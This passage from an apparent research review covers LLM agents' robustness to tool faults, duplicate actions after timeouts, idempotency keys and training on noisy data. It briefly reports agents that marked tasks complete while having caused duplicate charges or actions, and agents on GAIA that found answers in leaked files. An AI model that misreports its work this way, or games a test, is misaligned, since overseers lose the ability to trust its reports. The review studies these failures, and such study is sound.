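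$$C = 1 - \frac{c^*}{\max(c,\,c^*)}\cdot I,$$

where $c$ is the number of calls the agent made from the fault to the end, $c^*$ is the fewest it could have made, and $I$ is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that made eight calls where four would do has a cost of 0.5, and a failed run has a cost of 1.

The average cost can make a weak agent look better than it is, because a run that never reaches the fault counts as 0. Under silent permanent faults, Qwen3.5-397B succeeded on 2.25% of tasks with an average cost of 0.69, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 6.00% with an average cost of 0.92. Every failure after a fault counts as 1, so the Qwen model must have failed more than a quarter of the tasks without reaching the fault.

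The table gives success rates for four of the nine models. In each pair, the second figure comes from runs where the prompt included a warning about faulty tools.

| Model | Clean | Announced, temporary | Announced, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% / 75.5% | 27.0% / 39.5% | 5.8% / 27.8% | 6.0% / 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% / 65.3% | 30.0% / 42.5% | 6.8% / 43.3% | 9.0% / 34.0% |
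| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% / 44.3% | 22.8% / 25.3% | 9.5% / 9.3% | 7.3% / 9.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 42.3% / 48.8% | 18.8% / 24.0% | 3.3% / 9.5% | 2.3% / 6.0% |

Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 77% on clean tasks to 49% and 27% under announced faults and to about 6% under silent ones. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write the false values for the silent faults, with instructions to make them detectable by common sense alone. These included negative prices, bookings confirmed without a booking number, and records updated before their creation date. An invoice total misread as 7,860 euros would pass a common-sense check, so agents may do worse with plausible errors.

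The 27% for announced permanent faults is an average of very different results. When the failed step had a direct substitute, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 55% of tasks, almost the same as the 57% for temporary faults. On the chains with no substitute, where the right response was to stop and report, it succeeded on only 6%. But the standard prompt included an instruction to complete every part of the task and did not mention stopping, so some of these failures may come from following the prompt rather than misjudging the fault.

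### What a warning changed

In the warning, the agent was told that tools might fail or return unexpected data. It was also asked to consider whether each value was reasonable, and to stop and report if no tool could complete a step. With this warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did almost as well under announced temporary faults as on clean tasks. The model was already able to retry, just as the web agents were able to refresh a page but didn't.

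The warning also helped some models with silent faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate under temporary silent faults rose from 6.8% to 43.3%, so it could recognize many of the bad values once warned. MiniMax-M2.7 hardly improved. With the warning, the average recovery rate across all nine models was 81% for announced temporary faults and 38% for announced permanent ones, compared with about 28% for silent temporary faults and about 18% for silent permanent ones.

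Some of the improvement under permanent faults came from the instruction to stop. With the warning, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded on 49 more tasks with announced permanent faults. Of those, 26 were chains with no substitute, where stopping counts as success.

Zhu and colleagues also compared six open-weight models of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 17.85 percentage points in clean success, but only 4.88 points in the recovery rate. They conclude that recovery is a separate ability that larger models don't acquire automatically.

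The ratio is weak evidence for that. Three of the six models are Qwen models with 27, 35 and 397 billion parameters, and their clean scores were all between 41% and 43%. The upward trend must therefore come largely from differences between developers' models, which differ in much more than size. The recovery rate is also an average that includes silent faults, where nearly every model scored close to zero. However, models with high clean scores usually failed to handle silent faults unless they had a warning.

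### When the surprising value is right

Zhu and colleagues describe using the warning only on tasks that contained a fault. Their results therefore can't show whether the warning also makes agents reject correct values, which would be a serious problem if most tool results are correct.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether models accept a tool's result even when it is unexpected. It has 1,000 single-question tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, which returns a value that differs from the one the model probably remembers, such as a new share price. The tool's value is the right answer. The other 250 tasks need no tool.

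The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, used the tool correctly on 86.33% of the 750 tasks. It didn't call the tool on 11.80% of tasks and ignored the returned value on 1.74%. Most other models also skipped the tool far more often than they ignored its result. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, ignoring the result on 30.43% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B called a tool on 77.73% of the questions that didn't need one, which in real use would expose it to avoidable tool faults.

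Both experiments included Qwen3.6-27B. It ignored the tool's value on only 0.67% of Soni's tasks, and it succeeded on under 5% of ToolMaze tasks with silent faults when given no warning. Both results are what one would expect from a model that accepts nearly everything a tool returns, which Soni counts as success and Zhu and colleagues count as failure.

An agent could in principle do well on both. ToolMaze's false values are mostly impossible or contradict something else in the reply, whereas Soni's values are only unexpected. The agent would have to reject a stock count of −5 but accept a share price that has doubled. A developer who adds a warning to a prompt should therefore also test the prompt on correct but surprising values.

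### Five kinds of hazard in ToolBench-X

Tian and colleagues sorted faults by where they arise. Their test, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks, most of which need four tools. Each task contains one of five recoverable "hazards". By their count, the earlier AgentNoiseBench covers two of the five.

| Hazard | What goes wrong | Average accuracy of 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its documentation, for instance because a field has a new name | 42% |
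| Invocation error | The agent's arguments get lost or changed on the way to the tool | 26% |
| Execution failure | The tool receives a valid call, then times out or crashes | 33% |
| Output drift | The value is right but arrives in an unexpected format | 58% |
| Cross-source conflict | Several tools return incomplete or conflicting information | 32% |

The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks, and the weakest, Kimi-K2.6, solved 21.2%. Execution failures are usually announced, yet models did much worse with them than with output drift. An announcement doesn't make recovery easy, and a correct value in an odd format may do little harm even if it isn't flagged. But Tian and colleagues chose a hazard to suit each task and didn't report how models did on each hazard's tasks without the hazard, so some of these differences may come from the tasks.

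The loss of roughly 35 to 50 percentage points was measured on a subset of 200 tasks, so there is no clean score for the full set to compare with the 51.3%.

The way Tian and colleagues chose tasks doesn't seem to explain the loss. It could have exaggerated the loss if they had kept only tasks that a model had just solved. A model that solves any given clean task 80% of the time would have a clean score of 100% on those tasks, and a second run would bring it down to about 80% even without a fault. They write that they started from "previously successful baseline tools", which sounds like this kind of selection. But their appendix explains that they kept a task if running its tools in the right order produced the reference answer, and they then measured the models' clean scores in separate runs. The screening did remove tasks with broken tools or ambiguous instructions, so clean scores on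 unscreened requests would probably be lower.

Tian and colleagues compared giving agents hints about the faulty tools with giving them ten extra rounds. GPT-5.4-Mini reached 84.0% with hints and 52.0% with extra rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 77.5% and 53.5%. They conclude that agents mainly need a diagnosis rather than more computation.

But the prompt in their appendix limits an agent without hints to one retry for each failed tool, so some of the benefit of a hint may come from permission to keep trying. This could matter a good deal, because models most often responded to a first failure by calling the same tool again, in 44% to 76% of cases depending on the model. The testers also gave both kinds of help only after finding that the agent's answer was wrong. In actual use, nobody may know that the agent has failed, so a company could not expect to reach 84.0% by adding hints.

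Tian and colleagues also classified the failed runs. In 48.6% of them, the agent kept calling tools without recovering, and in 26.7% it gave up early or returned an invalid answer. Allowing more calls would not help the agents that gave up early, and forbidding agents to give up could make those that kept calling tools waste even more calls.

### Actions that succeed although the reply never arrives

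A timeout is an announced failure, but it shows only that no reply came in time. A retry may repeat an action that has already happened, such as a payment that went through before the request timed out. But if the agent wrongly assumes that the action happened, the action is never done.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on a simulated set of services called Limbo. The tasks include billing customers, sending emails and deploying software. A hidden ledger records every action, so an extra charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. The table compares the six strongest models with two weaker ones.

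| What actually happened | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate, six strongest models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action completed, reply lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Action completed | Server error | 8% | 47% |
| Action completed 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| Network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The strong models usually looked up whether the action had happened before they retried. This prevents duplicates when only the reply is missing. If the request is late, the agent finds nothing and resends it, and then the original arrives too. GPT-6 Astra caused duplicates in 25% of these runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%. Agents waited at least a minute before resending in 123 runs and caused a duplicate in every one. In nearly all of those runs, they were waiting out the lookup tool's documented delay, which doesn't indicate when a late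 request will arrive.

Li's instructions ended with a request to do everything exactly once. Without that request, the duplicate rate on faults that a lookup could have resolved rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models and from 4% to 7% for the stronger ones.

The agents rarely reported the problem. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent marked the task as completed in its final report, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. These faults were therefore silent to the person reading the report, even when they had begun with an error message.

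Weaker models can also make the opposite mistake. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models 12 tasks each in which the first attempt at an important action returned an ambiguous status. The models completed 70 of 180 clean runs, 67 of 180 when the action had taken effect, and 14 of 180 when it had not. In 235 of the 310 runs that reached the ambiguous reply, the model neither checked the result successfully nor retried successfully. Many of the 67 completions probably came from models that just carried on, which happened to be right because the action had worked, so they are weak evidence of robustness. The models Li tested, by contrast, completed the task in 99% of the runs where the original request had never executed.

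### Checking before retrying

A program between the agent and its tools can do the checking instead. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana tested such a program in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* in August 2026. When a tool's reply is unclear, the program checks whether the intended result exists and retries only if it doesn't. It also attaches an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice.

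They tested the program with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent activates a customer's account and sends a single welcome message. In the other, it records an invoice. At the low, medium and high fault levels, a call had a 5%, 20% or 35% chance of timing out, and smaller chances of returning delayed or partial results.

| Task | Fault level | Success, blind retry | Success, with checks | Duplicates, blind retry | Duplicates, with checks |
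|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

With blind retries at the high fault level, the agent recorded the invoice in 96% of runs, but 76% of runs contained a duplicate action. A test that measures only final success would miss nearly all of these duplicates.

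Each cell covers only 25 runs. Mansoor and colleagues describe the reduction in duplicates as significant in all six settings, but their figures for two of them narrowly miss the usual threshold. The comparison also favors the program, because the other agent was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The results clearly show that blind retries are harmful, but not how much the program would help an agent that already checks.

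A separate experiment on the customer task compared three policies for handling unclear replies. Retrying without checking succeeded in 58% of runs and created duplicates in 42%. Checking first and retrying only if necessary gave 72% success and 28% duplicates, while checking and never retrying gave 80% success and 20% duplicates. The difference between the last two may be chance. But if never retrying doesn't lower the success rate, most of the unclear replies in this simulation probably concerned actions that had already taken effect. Never retrying would leave work undone in settings where requests often disappear before they reach the service.

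The main burden is engineering time, because someone has to write a check for each kind of action. A check on an invoice has to cover the amount as well as whether the record exists, because a partial failure may have left the amount blank. Mansoor and colleagues give no figures for delay or computation, but Li measured both for a reproduction of the program. Across four models, a task took an average of 8.7 tool calls with or without the program, and average token use rose only from 15,500 to 15,700.

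The benefit was small too. The share of Li's runs in which everything happened exactly once went from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol, stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5, and rose from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. The stronger models already did their own checking, and the program's checks couldn't detect a late request either.

Li also tried a more elaborate program that added keys wherever a service accepted them, checked again after a delay and blocked repeats it could not verify. It raised MAI-Code-1.1-Flash's score to 76% but lowered GPT-6 Sol's to 76%. Models were told that the program would verify before any retry. In runs with late requests, GPT-6 Sol then asked a human operator for help 3% of the time instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The worst results came from software that retried automatically without showing the model the error, as many standard libraries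 do. It cut the share of runs without a duplicate or omission from 72% to 50% across the four models.

### Late requests and idempotency keys

Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests. Suppose the same timeout can occur whether the request is dead or will execute after a delay $\delta$. An agent that always completes the task within a time $T$ when the request is dead must resend it before $T$. Let $\lambda$ be the time a completed action takes to appear in a lookup. If $\delta > T + \lambda$, every lookup before $T$ gives the same result in both cases, so the agent will resend the request in both, and the late original will create a duplicate.

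An agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest possible delay. When every late request took 90 seconds, a program that waited 120 seconds before checking got exactly-once results in 99% of runs and took 3.8 simulated minutes per task instead of 2.9. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a program that waited an hour got them in only 84% of runs, and the average task took 49.9 minutes.

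Idempotency keys work better because the agent doesn't need to know whether its first request succeeded. If it sends the same key again, the service carries out the action only once, even if the original request arrives late. At first, only the billing service and one social network in Limbo accepted keys. When Li changed the other services to accept them, agents used keys in 98% of runs with faults, without any extra software. The duplicate rate fell from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice. With the same long and variable delays, agents with keys completed the action exactly once in 92% of runs and took 0.9 minutes on average. But many real services don't offer keys, and a company can't add them to someone else's service.

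The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the key off its first request or changed it for the retry. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes the result of each choice after a timeout when a lookup has found nothing.

| Agent's choice | Request is dead | Request is late | Request completed, lookup out of date |
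|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 action | 1 action | 1 action |
| Retry with a different key | 1 action | 2 actions | 2 actions |
| Wait or leave unresolved | 0 actions | 1 action | 1 action |

A retry with a different key can turn out well if the original request never takes effect. Liu and colleagues still count it as unjustified, because the agent couldn't have known that. They consider a retry justified only if the service guarantees that it won't repeat the action, or if there is proof that the original request ended without effect and can't take effect later.

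A small change in wording could also make an agent use the wrong key. Each prompt explained the service's rules and included the valid key, and some also included an invalid one. When the prompt labeled the invalid key an "Alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna retried safely in 39 of 40 cases. When the label was "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried safely in only 10 of 40, used the invalid key in 11, and left the task unresolved in 19. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra retried safely in all 40 cases with either label.

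## Whether coping with bad inputs is a skill of its own

If more capable agents automatically cope better with bad inputs, a company could choose an agent by its clean score and skip the harder tests. If coping is a separate skill, the clean score leaves it out. The useful quantity here is the share of its clean success that an agent keeps when its input is faulty, $k = r/s$. With it, the earlier formula becomes

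$$\text{end-to-end success} = s\,[\,q + (1-q)\,k\,].$$

If $k$ is the same for every agent, or higher for agents with higher clean scores, agents will rank the same in use as they do in clean tests, whatever the share of faulty tasks.

A high correlation between clean scores and scores with errors doesn't show whether coping with bad inputs is a separate skill. An agent that fails a task with correct input will usually fail it with faulty input too, so the two scores would rise together even if $k$ had nothing to do with capability. A better test is whether $k$ rises with the clean score, whether larger models keep more of their success, and whether training can change one score without the other. The evidence suggests that capability helps, but that much of the variation in how well agents cope is independent of their clean scores.

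### Models with similar clean scores

Wang and colleagues tested 25 model configurations on about 70 tasks, a quarter of τ²-bench, running each task four times. Average success fell from 64% to 56% when the simulated customer rambled or contradicted itself. With tool errors it fell to 42%, and failed calls did the most harm. They suggest that a model can often repair a muddled request from general knowledge, but can't reconstruct a fact that only the tool could supply.

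| Model | Clean | With tool errors | Share kept ($k$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, thinking | 0.87 | 0.56 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 75% |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.74 | 0.48 | 65% |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 70% |

Across all 25 configurations, the share of the clean score kept under bad inputs has a correlation of 0.53 with the clean score itself. Stronger models tended to cope better, but there were many exceptions. For example, DeepSeek-R1 had one of the lowest clean scores but kept a larger share of it than Qwen3-Max, which had the highest.

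The change of leader matters less than it might seem, because Qwen3-Max would still do better overall than GPT-5.2 if more than about 45% of tasks were free of errors. With only 70 tasks, leads of five or six points could also be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues tuned their noise to hurt the performance of a reference model, which appears to have been o3. Yet o3 kept a larger share of its success than the other models did. The tuning may have found errors that are hard for models in general, as intended, rather than weaknesses peculiar to o3.

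They also conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that models which reason at length before acting were less robust in most settings. They think such models build elaborate explanations around false information instead of discarding it. Their published scores don't fit this well. Of the eight models tested both with and without extended reasoning, six kept a larger share of their τ²-bench success under tool errors when they used it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, kept 78% with reasoning and 68% without. The two modes were about equal on the question-answering tasks.

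*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on ten sets of tasks. Each tool call had a 40% chance of a fault, up to five per task. Six kinds of fault were announced, such as timeouts and expired credentials, and three were silent: partial, outdated or false data. Scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set. The exception was a small gain on 50 tasks, which could easily be chance.

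One set of 473 retail tasks comes close to an ideal test of this question because all seven models scored nearly the same under clean conditions.

| Model | Clean | With faults | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 71.0% | 61.3% | 86% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.7% | 58.8% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.0% | 54.1% | 73% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.2% | 49.1% | 70% |
| GLM-4.7 | 72.7% | 43.8% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 41.9% | 63% |
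| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 71.9% | 25.2% | 35% |

The models' scores span 7 percentage points on the clean test and 36 with faults. Qwen3-4B-Thinking is less than a point behind Qwen3-235B on the clean test and far cheaper to run, so someone choosing by clean score would have no reason to prefer the larger model. With faults, however, the larger model succeeded more than twice as often as the smaller one.

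On the telecom tasks from τ²-bench, the models' scores without faults ranged from 21% to 91%, and adding faults didn't change their order, apart from two that had tied. Differences this large outweigh differences in how well the models cope with faults. Similarly, OpenAI's voice agent kept its lead in retail even though its score fell the most with realistic audio.

### Whether larger models cope better

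In the retail results, the larger Qwen3 models kept more of their clean success, even though clean scores were similar across sizes. Size therefore seems to have helped the models cope with bad inputs in a way the clean test did not show. But the pattern was reversed on the multi-turn tasks from BFCL, where Qwen3-8B kept 56% of its clean success, Qwen3-32B kept 48% and Qwen3-235B kept 44%.

Zhou and colleagues studied model size using AgentRobustBench, which has 199 short tasks and 22 kinds of disturbance. They tested 21 models, nearly all with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and grouped the disturbances by the part of the POMDP they affect.

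| Group | What changes | Typical loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos and rewording in the request or tool descriptions | Under 5 |
| Action | An extra tool with the same name or a similar function | 10–20 |
| Reward | Misleading names and descriptions, such as "_Fast" on the wrong tool | About 40 |
| Transition | An error in reply to the first tool call | About 30 |

None of the four kinds of disturbance in the "observation" group deliberately replaces a correct reading with a plausible wrong one, so the small loss in that group doesn't mean that misread inputs are harmless. A reader can usually tell what a misspelled word should have been, and a reworded request keeps its meaning. But when an invoice total of 1,860 euros is misread as 7,860, the wrong figure gives no clue to the right one.

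In the "transition" group, the first call always returns an error, and the model gets one more turn to make the right call. Larger models were not consistently better at this. LoopTool-32B scored 77.9% on clean tasks and about 38% after an error, while the 8-billion-parameter version scored 71.4% and 42%. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B both scored about 75% on clean tasks, but 50% and 38% after an error. The confidence intervals for these drops are about 7 points either way, so the LoopTool result is weak evidence that larger models handle errors worse. It does show that a model can score higher on clean tasks without handling errors any better.

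ToolMaze also found that success in error-free runs rose with model size much faster than recovery from errors did. In all three experiments, though, even models from the same family differ in training as well as size, so training experiments that start from the same model give clearer evidence.

### Training on errors

Zhou and colleagues borrowed a method from robotics called domain randomization. A robot trained in a simulator may fail in the real world because real friction or lighting differs slightly from the simulation. Developers therefore vary these conditions during training, so the real ones are more likely to fall within the range the robot has trained on.

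For tool use, Zhou and colleagues started from an existing recipe that trains Qwen2.5-3B on 4,000 clean examples with reinforcement learning. The model tries each task several times and learns from the attempts that earn higher rewards, which are given for choosing the right tool and arguments. The researchers kept the recipe but replaced the examples with 3,984 altered ones, drawn evenly from the 16 kinds of disturbance in the first three groups. They left out errors returned by tools, so any improvement on those errors would have to carry over from training on the other kinds of disturbance.

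When its first call returned an error, the model trained on clean examples lost 31.5 percentage points, and the model trained on altered examples lost 23.1. The paper therefore reports that training on altered examples closed about 27% of the gap. Its results for the same model with other training affect how that figure should be interpreted.

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Clean tasks | After a tool error |
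|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Imitation of clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, altered examples | 64.3% | 41.2% |

Before any of this training, the model lost only 23.7 points to tool errors. Clean training increased this loss, and training on altered examples brought it back to about its original size, with slightly higher overall success. The model that imitated clean examples could hardly respond to errors, presumably because its examples included no failed calls.

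Clean reinforcement learning had a similar effect on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its clean score rose from 57.3% to 70.4%, while its score after an error fell from about 37% to 33%. The fall is small enough to be chance, but if the ability to handle errors came automatically with clean performance, the score after an error should have risen too.

The altered examples seem to have helped by making the model more likely to try again after a tool error. Failures after such errors fell from 808 to 702. Cases in which the model gave up without making another call dropped from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose only from 428 to about 462, so many of the extra attempts were right.

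*Learning to Act under Noise* presents *NoisyAgent*, a method that trains models on complete conversations, where they see what their tools return and can respond. At most half of the practice runs contain noise. The noise gets harder and more common once the model's success rate on noisy runs is within 5 percentage points of its rate on clean runs. The table compares *NoisyAgent* with the same reinforcement-learning method trained only on clean runs, averaged over the three customer-service domains of τ²-bench.

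| Model and training | Clean | With noise | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 28.3% | 22.7% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B, clean training | 41.0% | 32.9% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B, noisy training | 42.8% | 37.6% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 38.7% | 29.7% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B, clean training | 49.6% | 38.7% | 78% |
| Qwen3-32B, noisy training | 51.7% | 44.2% | 85% |

Here clean training raised both scores roughly in proportion, so the share kept stayed almost unchanged. Noisy training raised both the scores and the share kept. This result is more favorable to clean training than Zhou and colleagues' result, possibly because the models practiced whole tasks instead of only choosing the right call. A model practicing whole tasks may recover from its own mistakes even if its tools always work.

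The rise in the share kept is probably close to a best case, because the training noise resembled the noise in the test, AgentNoiseBench, and several researchers worked on both the training and the test. Mixing clean and noisy practice runs also mattered a good deal. On food-delivery tasks with noise, Qwen3-8B scored 11.8% without training, 13.3% when every practice run contained noise, and 21.5% after the full training.

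The trained agent also coped better in a different way from the one Zhou and colleagues trained. It made fewer tool calls, whereas theirs tried again. On noisy retail tasks, it made 11.4 calls per conversation instead of 13.7 and wrote replies about twice as long. The difference suggests that coping with bad inputs isn't a single habit that developers can train into a model.

### Training and written guidance

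Chen and colleagues improved an agent's handling of faults with almost no change in its score on fault-free tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B on retail tasks that called for different responses to a fault. In some, a retry could work. In others, they blocked a tool for the whole conversation, so the agent had to switch to another, or they blocked every route, so it had to stop and hand off the customer. They fixed the right response in advance because, when faults are random, an agent can be rewarded for blindly retrying and look robust just because the fault happened to clear.

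The model also received written notes that listed which tools could replace which, when to retry, check or stop, and how often recovery had worked for each tool and type of error. On 402 new tasks, Qwen3-4B's success rate with faults rose from 20.1% to 36.9% with the notes alone, 26.4% with training alone, and 40.8% with both. Its success rate without faults stayed between 63.9% and 65.3%, so a test without faults would have missed these improvements.

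The notes give the model information as well as improving its decisions, so their effect doesn't reflect only skill. They also changed after each test task depending on whether the agent had succeeded, which a company often wouldn't know. But most of the benefit didn't depend on these updates. On a larger set that included the training tasks, when faults were present, the agent succeeded on 23.2% of tasks without notes, 37.8% with fixed notes and 41.6% with updated notes.

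Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fault in 40% of calls is severe. When they reduced the rate to 5%, Qwen3-4B without help succeeded on 53.2% of tasks, about 11 percentage points below its clean score. With training and notes, it succeeded on 62.2%, less than 2 points below. So how well a model copes with faults can still matter when they are fairly rare.

What the agents learned didn't carry over well to other kinds of problems. The notes raised success by 18 to 25 points on tasks with timeouts, rate limits, server errors or malformed replies, but lowered it by 4.6 points on tasks with false data, where training raised it by 10.5 points. Outside retail, training alone added only 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on BFCL, and made no clear difference on telecom tasks.

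Zhou and colleagues found similar limits. In a separate comparison, they trained a model on typos and extra tools, then tested it on misleading tool names. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. When the training also included misleading names, accuracy rose to 30.3%, so training on the other errors alone produced about a third of that gain. An agent that handles one kind of error well may therefore need separate training and testing for another.

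### Princeton's tests of newer models

Rabanser and colleagues, who found little harm from injected faults, treat reliability as independent of capability. They argue that a weak agent can be reliable at the few things it does and a strong one can be erratic. Besides the fault test, they ran an environment test, which changes the form of tool data but not its meaning (for instance by reordering fields, renaming parameters or writing dates differently), and a test that rewords the instructions. Each robustness score is $k$, capped at 1.

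Princeton University keeps updated results online. Its *Provider* page for Google covers several generations of Gemini, and other pages cover single models, including *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. "Clean" refers to the 26 airline tasks that remained after the audit for grading errors.

| Model | Accuracy | Faults | Environment | Rewording |
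|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Newer models from Google and OpenAI mostly did as well as their predecessors or better. Gemini Flash improved on all three tests, and GPT-5.5 did no worse when faults or rewording were introduced. These strong results support the view that developers' general progress also makes agents more robust, but they don't establish whether the companies trained specifically for robustness.

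Claude 3 Haiku's scores show why a ratio near 1 needs careful interpretation. If each condition had 78 runs, which fits the published figures, Haiku succeeded 16 times with the original data formats and 15 times with the changed ones. The few tasks it could do were probably easy ones where faults had little chance to interfere. Its successor, Claude 3.5 Haiku, solved about twice as many tasks but had a ratio of 0.81 with faults, according to an earlier version of the results, Princeton University's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

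Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages scores on the airline tasks and GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. Across its 15 agents, the fault score has almost no correlation with accuracy (0.05). The three least accurate agents all score 1.00, as do several of the most accurate. This is only weak evidence for a separate skill, because eight of the 15 agents have the highest possible score and the test can't show which of them copes best. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling and say that the changes they tested are only some of those that agents meet in practice.

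Princeton's milder faults probably explain much of why its results differ from those of the other experiments. When Chen and colleagues put faults in 20% of calls, Qwen3-4B's success rate fell by nearly half from its fault-free level. Qwen3-4B is much smaller than the newer models in Princeton's tests, but some of the faults it faced were also silent. Princeton's test uses API, authentication and tool-calling faults, which an agent can often notice and work around.

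The online results also correct an earlier problem with GAIA. Agents could find the right answers in a file or on websites that had copied the tasks, and an agent that can look up the answer hardly needs working tools. After closing these routes, Rabanser and colleagues still found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable overall. Overall reliability also includes whether an agent gets the same result each time and predicts when it is likely to be wrong, so this finding doesn't contradict the high fault scores.

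Newer models that handle simple faults well can still differ on harder ones. In Li's experiments, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differed when requests arrived late.

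## How early errors compound and when they are corrected

Most useful tasks take many steps, so even an agent that handles a single fault well may fail if it encounters enough of them. In the simplest model, each of $n$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$, and any failed step makes the task fail, so the chance of success is $p^n$. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would complete a 20-step task only about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$).

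Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this formula around to find the number of steps $H_s$ at which success falls to a given rate $s$:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At $p = 0.95$, success falls to 50% after about 14 steps, and at $p = 0.99$, after about 69. A small gain in accuracy per step therefore lets an agent complete much longer tasks, and a parser or tool that slightly raises the error rate per step can undo that gain. Sinha and colleagues use the model only as an illustration, because real agents don't satisfy its assumptions.

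### Errors that get fixed and errors that get reused

The model doesn't account for agents correcting their errors. If the agent catches and fixes 80% of its errors, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and success over 20 steps rises to 82%. How many errors an agent catches depends on the kind of error. An agent that fixes every reported error but no silent ones reaches 82% success if 80% of its errors are reported, but only 60% if half are.

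The model also includes a new chance of error at every step, but an agent may read an invoice once and use the same figure at all 20 steps. If it has a 5% chance of misreading the figure, it will have the right one at every step in 95% of its tasks.

| Errors in a 20-step task, each with a 5% chance | Tasks with no uncorrected error |
|---|---|
| New error possible at every step, none fixed | 36% |
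| New error possible at every step, half fixed | 60% |
| New error possible at every step, 80% fixed | 82% |
| One reading, reused at every step | 95% |

If the agent fixes nothing, one step in 20 is wrong on average, whether it takes a new reading at each step or reuses one. Independent errors affect 64% of tasks, usually at one or two steps each, while a reused misreading affects 5% of tasks at all 20 steps. A reused error is also harder to catch, because comparing steps can't expose it. The payment of 7,860 euros, for example, agreed with every other entry in the agent's log.

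Real tasks fall between these extremes. Lim and colleagues report that missed objects did the most harm on long household tasks, where the losses compounded across sub-goals. The effects of different errors can also overlap, because a task that has already failed from one error can't fail again from another. In Ray and colleagues' phone calls, noise, accents and turn-taking lowered performance by 17 percentage points when combined, while their separate effects add up to 21.

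### How one mistake can lead to others

A mistake can also put an agent in a situation where it is more likely to make another. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analyzed this problem in 2010 for imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert's decisions. Suppose a step costs between 0 and 1, depending on how badly it goes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the agent departs from the expert's choice in the situations that the expert normally meets. Over $T$ steps, they proved that

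$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J(\hat{\pi})$ is the agent's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's.

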